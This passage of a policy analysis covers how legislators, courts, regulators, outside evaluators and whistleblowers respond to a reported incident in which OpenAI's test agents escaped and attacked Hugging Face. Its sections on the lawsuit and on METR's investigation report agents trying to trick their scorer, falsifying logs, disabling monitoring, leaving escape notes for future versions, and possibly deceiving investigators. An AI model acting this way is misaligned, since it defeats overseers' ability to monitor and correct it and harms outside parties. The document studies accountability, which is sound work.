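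The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train exceeds only the EU's. Many of the Claude models that fall outside the state laws therefore probably fall under the EU's rules, though Anthropic has not disclosed how many used fewer than 10^25 operations. Unlike the state thresholds, the EU's is only a presumption. The Commission can designate a smaller model because of what it can do, and a provider can argue that a larger one does not belong in the category.

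Even the lower threshold will become less useful as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and would drop below the EU's threshold soon afterwards. The real rate may be faster or slower, but it seems fairly clear that the computing needed will fall, since Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms.

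The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But he also says Anthropic does not know how much computing power its competitors use. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because the break-in caused no injuries and nowhere near $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' concealment met the definition of deception. California would therefore need to change its definition of an incident as well as its threshold.

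Any such threshold is hard to enforce because developers usually keep their computing totals private for competitive reasons. When a state office receives no report, it can't tell whether nothing happened, the model fell below the threshold, or the company broke the law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which models are covered. The legislature would have to make any changes itself.

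Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks argues that a draft federal bill with the lower figure would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. He attributes the bill to Anthropic. He is probably right that 10^25 operations will become affordable for many companies, but a revenue test like California's would spare small ones most of the paperwork.

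Other single measurements of training have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied with figures reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have caught the weaker model first. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models with resident outside auditors and checks on how far AI is speeding up research. These would probably track danger better, but a company can't know a test result until it has built the model, whereas it can add up its computing before training starts.

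### More state laws, and no federal override

California enacted several more AI safety laws in autumn 2026, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Newsom's government has also recommended much stronger measures, which are not yet law. Under these proposals, the state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and could cap the computing power that a company devotes to AI research done by AI. Independent evaluators would continuously oversee every major developer. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

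Congress could override all of this with a weaker federal law, but by early December 2026 it had not. Wiblin, who is campaigning for the Californian plan, thinks an override is very unlikely in the current session and sees a court challenge as the bigger risk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress after Democrats won six more governorships in November.

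SB 53 and the RAISE Act each allow a state office to let developers follow federal incident reporting rules instead of the state's, as long as the federal rules are about as strict or stricter. New York would still receive copies of the reports. California has made no such provision, so its emergency office could stop learning of incidents if companies began reporting to the federal government instead.

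### What a British law would cover

Britain has no equivalent of these laws. If AI agents broke into a British company during testing, their developer would have no duty, as an AI developer, to tell the government. Existing law puts more of the reporting burden on the victim, which generally has to notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours if the agents accessed personal data.

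The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend rules from 2018 that protect essential services such as energy, water and transport. The version ministers introduced in November 2025 would add data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. All of them would have to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

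A frontier developer that ran a large data centre in Britain or sold cloud computing there could come under these rules, but only for that part of its business. The bill would not require the developer to publish a safety framework, report on new models or assess the risks of internal deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to compare the bill's protections with the evidence it hears about companies' safety testing and incident reporting.

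Ministers could bring AI developers within the cyber rules, but those rules are mainly about harm to a company's own services. If escaped agents broke into a hospital's IT supplier, the supplier would have to report within 24 hours, possibly without knowing that the intruder was an AI. The AI's developer might have logs that identified the model and recorded every step it took, but the bill would not require the developer to tell anyone.

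## Investigations and lawsuits by existing regulators

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. The state's SB 53 did not apply to the break-in, so its attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Regulators elsewhere have no mandate to supervise AI, so they similarly investigate whether developers have met duties that apply to businesses generally.

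### Older laws that reach AI developers

In the United States, officials usually rely on consumer protection law. It forbids companies to mislead the public, so an official who doubts a developer's safety claims can demand evidence of what its staff knew at the time, including test results and internal warnings. One drawback is that officials have fewer claims to check when a company says little about safety.

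Regulators can act quickly under privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy notices, age checks and ways to object to the use of personal data, but neither the order nor these changes gave Italians any information about the model's dangerous abilities.

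Computer-misuse law fits this break-in badly because the main American and British offences depend on what a person knew or intended. OpenAI told its agents to attack a test system, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the company wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. He compares AI to a tool that carries out a person's instructions. The comparison is less helpful when the tool does something nobody ordered than when a person orders an attack.

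Charity law reaches OpenAI because a nonprofit foundation controls it. Google and Meta have no such parent.

### What a subpoena asks for

An investigation usually starts with a demand for documents. Alabama sent one to OpenAI on 20 August 2026 under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests and sets a response deadline of 14 September. The state wanted every document about the July break-in and the tests that led to it, the names of everyone involved, and a description of the safety measures in place. It also asked for notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls.

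The instructions make evasion risky. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI has to say who destroyed it, when and why. If it withholds a document as legally privileged, it has to list the document and explain its claim. The person who compiles the response must swear that the search was complete and that the answers are not misleading. OpenAI did not have to swear to its reply to House members that month.

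Alabama asked OpenAI for the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Investigators need to know whom to interview, but to comply OpenAI would have to draw up a list of its internal critics, which could put those employees at risk of retaliation. Alabama and 14 other states had already told the company in their August letter to make sure that nobody suffered for whistleblowing.

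Investigators can then question witnesses under oath. If a company refuses to cooperate, investigators have to ask a court to enforce their demands. Many investigations end in a settlement, in which the company promises to change its conduct, often without admitting wrongdoing. Otherwise the attorney general can drop the matter or sue. A lawsuit leads to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and let the other side's lawyers question witnesses.

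Legal discovery can reveal information that companies would not volunteer. In Elon Musk's private lawsuit against OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for directors accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. The transcript became public within weeks.

### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It sued less than seven weeks later in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, which is the controlling nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. The state also listed 100 unnamed "Does" so it can add other people or companies later.

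The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off experimental models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" that agents were escaping and misusing other people's systems. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Meanwhile, the company assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments.

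According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This helps the state argue that OpenAI had not fixed the problem by then.

The state's account of how OpenAI discovered the attack needs checking. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI had earlier said that its own security staff noticed the unusual activity. Both accounts could be true if Hugging Face's warning helped the staff work out what the activity was. OpenAI's alert logs and messages from 19 and 20 July should show how much its own monitoring contributed.

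The most useful fact in the complaint so far is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. House Democrats asked for a similar count in August but did not receive one. OpenAI may have given California the figure in a briefing rather than in a formal response to the subpoena, but a subpoena still gives a company a stronger reason to be forthcoming.

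OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The state responds by citing the June intrusion into the Australian health statistics portal, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

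California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoena with only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

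#### The two legal claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so a civil court could consider rules on unauthorised computer access without a criminal trial. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to. "Unfair" is vaguer and gives the judge more discretion.

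The second claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was the main victim in July, and that cybersecurity tests also help people defend their systems. The state therefore has to persuade the court that the danger of future break-ins is serious enough to count as a nuisance already.

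California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that such an order would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

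The civil penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Penalties for misleading statements could be much larger. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at a rate of $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

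OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins, so he has a point about fairness, but another company's failures would not make OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards true.

No court has ruled on any of the allegations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal answer may come in the second half of December, or later if the parties agree to more time.

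### Other lawsuits and state investigations

Four days before California sued, four campaign groups sued all of the large American developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It cites several smaller incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups are suing under the same state law as Bonta, but unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. Senator Josh Hawley wants to make it easier to sue developers. His 2025 bill with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would let officials and injured people sue over defective AI products.

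The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August are all Republicans, whereas Bonta is a Democrat. They include the attorneys general of Alabama, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. According to the Iowa Attorney General, the group also told OpenAI to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks in internal tests until it could show that it can run such tests safely. Stopping would reduce the risk of another escape, but OpenAI would also learn less about how well its models can hack.

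Most of the states' lawsuits against AI companies concern chatbots. Kentucky's case against Character.AI was the first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI, and Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten legal claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, which it opened after prosecutors read a gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

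These cases are mainly about what ChatGPT says to its users, especially children, but they could also produce evidence about safety decisions more generally. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, and a court that examined this claim would need to see how managers responded when staff raised safety concerns.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

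California and Delaware had a chance to impose safety conditions on OpenAI before any of these incidents. In 2025 the company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A charity owned the assets, so the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could examine the plan.

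California Attorney General Rob Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, both raised safety concerns during their reviews of OpenAI's recapitalisation plan. In a September 2025 letter quoted in Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they told OpenAI's board that "adequate safety measures" to prevent harm had to come before benefits to humanity. On 28 October, after an investigation of about a year and a half, Bonta announced that he had secured concessions from OpenAI, including a promise to prioritise safety. His statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), also mentions a commitment to stay in California.

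Jennings said she would not object if certain conditions were met. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. In safety and security decisions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require extra precautions or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

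The committee's chair sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but not on the company's board. The chair can still attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. Delaware's attorney general has much less access. OpenAI must tell the office in advance about significant changes to its governance, but this requirement does not give the office a right to see incident logs. California can also use its ordinary powers to investigate charities.

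There is little public evidence that either state used these conditions in 2026. In May, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). After the break-in, Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. But the two claims in Bonta's lawsuit rest on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not on a breach of the 2025 agreement.

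He may have had good reason to avoid the agreement. To show a breach, he would have to identify a specific promise OpenAI failed to keep, and a committee can meet all its formal duties and still miss a danger. The committee's minutes would show whether anyone told it about the unauthorised message board in May, and whether it recommended stopping the tests. Since the foundation is now a defendant, the state can request those minutes in discovery.

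### The Federal Trade Commission's two inquiries

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they deal with the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It asked how they tested for harm before and after release, and how they made money from keeping users engaged.

The FTC can order a study like this without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, and the companies have to answer. It does not appear to have published any findings from the 2025 study. Its study of social media companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, although one on partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers took only a year. The 2025 study has a narrower subject, but the law lets the FTC ask about a company's business practices generally, so it could use the same power to study how developers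 contain agents during tests.

The second inquiry is a law enforcement investigation by the FTC. The agency took early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and news of the investigation emerged at the end of September 2026. In October, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also reports that the agency plans to question top executives.

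The FTC could find that the companies deceived customers about safety, or that they acted unfairly by causing substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Unfairness is harder to prove when an agent breaks into another company's computers and consumers lose little. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* notes that FTC investigations can end in large settlements or in no action at all. In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about personal data and model development, and no public case followed.

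Politics may affect the outcome too. Ferguson also belongs to a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. But President Trump has said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies will rein in the industry if necessary. He opposes new AI rules, so enforcing existing ones may be his administration's main way of showing that it takes the incidents seriously.

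### Ofcom and Grok

In January 2026, users of the social network X were using its built-in AI model, Grok, to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Some of the images showed children. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act 2023. On 16 January the California Attorney General ordered xAI, Grok's developer, to stop (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

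The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including before they make a significant change to their service. Ofcom could therefore investigate whether X had considered possible misuse of Grok before releasing the feature. Ofcom can demand information and fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher.

Ofcom could act if Grok produced an illegal image on X, where other users could see it. But in February it said it could not investigate the creation of such images in Grok's separate app, because of how the Act applies to chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI over their use of personal data.

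The table shows how far each inquiry can reach into a model's wider dangers.

| Inquiry | What officials can ask | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit | How OpenAI contains and monitors models during tests, and what it told the public | Other developers, and dangers unrelated to the alleged deception or nuisance |
| OpenAI's charity conditions | What the safety committee knew and which precautions it required | Developers that no charity controls |
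| FTC study, 2025 | How companies test companion chatbots for harm to children | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| FTC investigation, 2026 | Security incidents, safeguards and marketing claims | Dangers with no likely harm to consumers |
| Ofcom's investigation | Whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content from Grok | Dangerous abilities that produce no illegal content on X |

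### What litigation adds, and what it costs

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, sees two possible benefits from California's suit. A judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring, and discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. The account could come much sooner than an order, because discovery does not depend on the state winning. But a judge can let OpenAI keep sensitive documents confidential, in which case Bonta's lawyers would learn more than the public or other regulators.

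Public nuisance cases can be very slow. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000 for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. An appeal court largely accepted the argument in 2017, and the companies agreed to pay $305 million in 2019. The appeal ruling helps Bonta because it applied nuisance law to companies' business decisions. Courts elsewhere may disagree. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, finding that the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

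A ruling for California would also leave open how strong a test environment has to be, because the court can decide whether OpenAI misled people without settling that question. An order that only required "secure" testing would lead to another dispute after the next escape, so the state would need experts to help write specific requirements and someone to check compliance.

Outside assessments required by a settlement can miss serious problems, as the FTC's experience with Facebook shows. Under a 2012 settlement, outside assessors had to examine the company's privacy practices every two years. The assessor's report for 2015 to 2017 found Facebook's controls effective, although the data firm Cambridge Analytica had been using data from tens of millions of accounts. The settlement still allowed the FTC to fine Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

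Lawsuits may also make companies less candid. California built part of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures, so a company could decide to publish less about its next incident. That would also be risky, because the gap between 27 disclosed incidents and more than 80 is among the most damaging facts in the complaint.

A settlement could close the case before much evidence becomes public. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, and did not disclose the terms. A state attorney general usually files a settlement with the court, so the public can read the company's promises, but the underlying documents can stay private. Bonta could make any settlement conditional on OpenAI publishing a list of incidents in which it lost control of a model, with the date, model and consequences of each.

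## What insiders and outside evaluators tell public bodies

Officials get more from a subpoena or a lawsuit when they already know which records to ask for. They often learn this from employees who speak out, or from outside evaluators to whom a company has given access.

An insider can take a concern to a regulator, a prosecutor, a legislator or a reporter. Former employees testified in both New York and London in October 2026. Evaluators mostly reach public bodies by publishing reports, though some also work with governments directly. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, is a partner of AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. An employee may have seen managers make a disputed decision, but may know only one team's work or hold a grudge. An evaluator can review records more systematically, but only those the company provides.

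In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak up about safety. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* quotes their argument that employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

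In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's office asked the company for the agreements but had not received them by the start of August, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI said that it had already cancelled the clauses against criticising the company, and that its policy protected reports to any government agency.

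In April 2025, former OpenAI employees also wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, joining Nobel laureates and law professors in urging them to stop the company's restructuring. They warned that the plan would end the nonprofit's control, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort*. The restructuring went ahead that October, but the nonprofit kept control. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the nonprofit keeping control.

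### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate it. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice, for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 26 August 2026) describes the terms of their investigation.

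OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the agreement excluded both. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

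Within those limits, the team had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to their main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On the first two visits the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed this out, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The team then took 100 random messages, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. A committee usually can't estimate what is missing when a company chooses which documents to provide.

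The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated through the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible as set. They looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as other commands. The team found only small experiments, but could not rule out having missed subtler cases. Anyone who obtains a developer's logs, including a court, will therefore need to check whether the agents tampered with them.

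The team could not question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol made up most of the other 5 per cent. The investigators caught it making errors and admitted that they could not rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them.

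OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a basic description of its scope and terms. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and let the team quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its need for future access may be a more serious threat to its independence. The investigators admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

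### How legislators used the report

Josh Hawley relied on the investigation when he opened his Senate inquiry in September. MeriTalk (2026) reports that his letter to OpenAI cited the scale of the agents' activity and how closely they had coordinated. Hawley also objected that the auditors could not query the main model, asked why they had received only limited access to some records, and requested the agreements governing their work. The report could not support his charge that OpenAI had knowingly let the tests continue, because METR did not examine when the company learned what its agents were doing.

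Representative Greg Casar complained to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release", according to Mother Jones. He was right on that point, because readers of the report cannot check the transcripts behind it.

A company could choose a friendly investigator, but METR has publicly contradicted companies that gave it access. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

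OpenAI probably influenced the result more through the terms of its agreement with METR than through its choice of METR. The day before the agreement, METR had published its own proposal for investigating such incidents. As The Decoder describes it, investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The agreement left out both subjects, as well as whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. A regulator with its own powers could have insisted on examining all of these.

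### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR's next large investigation lasted much longer but gave the public less evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

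METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. A legislator deciding how soon new rules are needed would want to know how METR reached these figures. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

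Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The reason is plausible, because a competitor could copy whatever was causing the acceleration. Anthropic also let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion less than two months after its own chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

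The risk of helping competitors is a reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from every public body. Anthropic could give AISI or the EU AI Office the unredacted report in confidence so that their specialists could check METR's reasoning.

### What the law protects insiders from

Whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that these laws did little for the signatories of the 2024 letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Newer laws and bills are meant to protect people who report such risks.

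California's SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on older laws. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year.

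A 2019 EU directive protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and makes the employer prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. A danger is covered only if it involves a breach of law, but ignoring a serious danger could breach the Act's rules on systemic risk.

The European Commission's AI Office has a secure online tool that lets people who work with AI providers report possible violations, and the Commission promises to treat their information confidentially. An employee in San Francisco could use it to send the Office useful evidence. But the EU's whistleblower directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so it probably would not help that employee challenge a dismissal in California.

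British law protects workers who reasonably believe that they are revealing a danger to someone's health or safety and that doing so is in the public interest. The danger need not be illegal, and a confidentiality agreement cannot override the protection. Deciding whom to tell is difficult. Workers get fairly strong protection if they go to an official on a government list, but only about matters within that official's remit. MPs are on the list, but only for subjects that another listed body covers. Britain has no frontier AI regulator to list, and AISI does not appear to be listed. Parliamentary privilege also protects an employee who gives evidence to a select committee.

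The United States has no federal law specific to AI whistleblowers. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Grassley tried to pass the bill without a formal vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

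| | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or a regulator; the public in limited cases |
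| UK law | Workers, including former workers | Dangers to health or safety, crimes and other breaches of legal duties | The employer or a listed official; others under stricter conditions |
| US bill (not law) | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to address specific dangers | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |

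An outside evaluator like METR does not have the status of a regulator on any of these lists. An employee who tells METR something the company wanted kept secret may therefore have little protection, even if the company invited METR to investigate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals became public on 1 October, less than three weeks after Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators wider access to the company. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

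OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

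The researchers called these reasons a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the true reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

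Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the access removed. In their joint letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said she had opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive.

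METR declined to comment on the dismissals, so the public has not heard from the other party to Korbak's conversations. OpenAI's public statements are too general to check. The company may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, and a company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who is also a critic. The messages to METR, the written policy at the time and the company's investigation file would show whether Korbak had exceeded his instructions.

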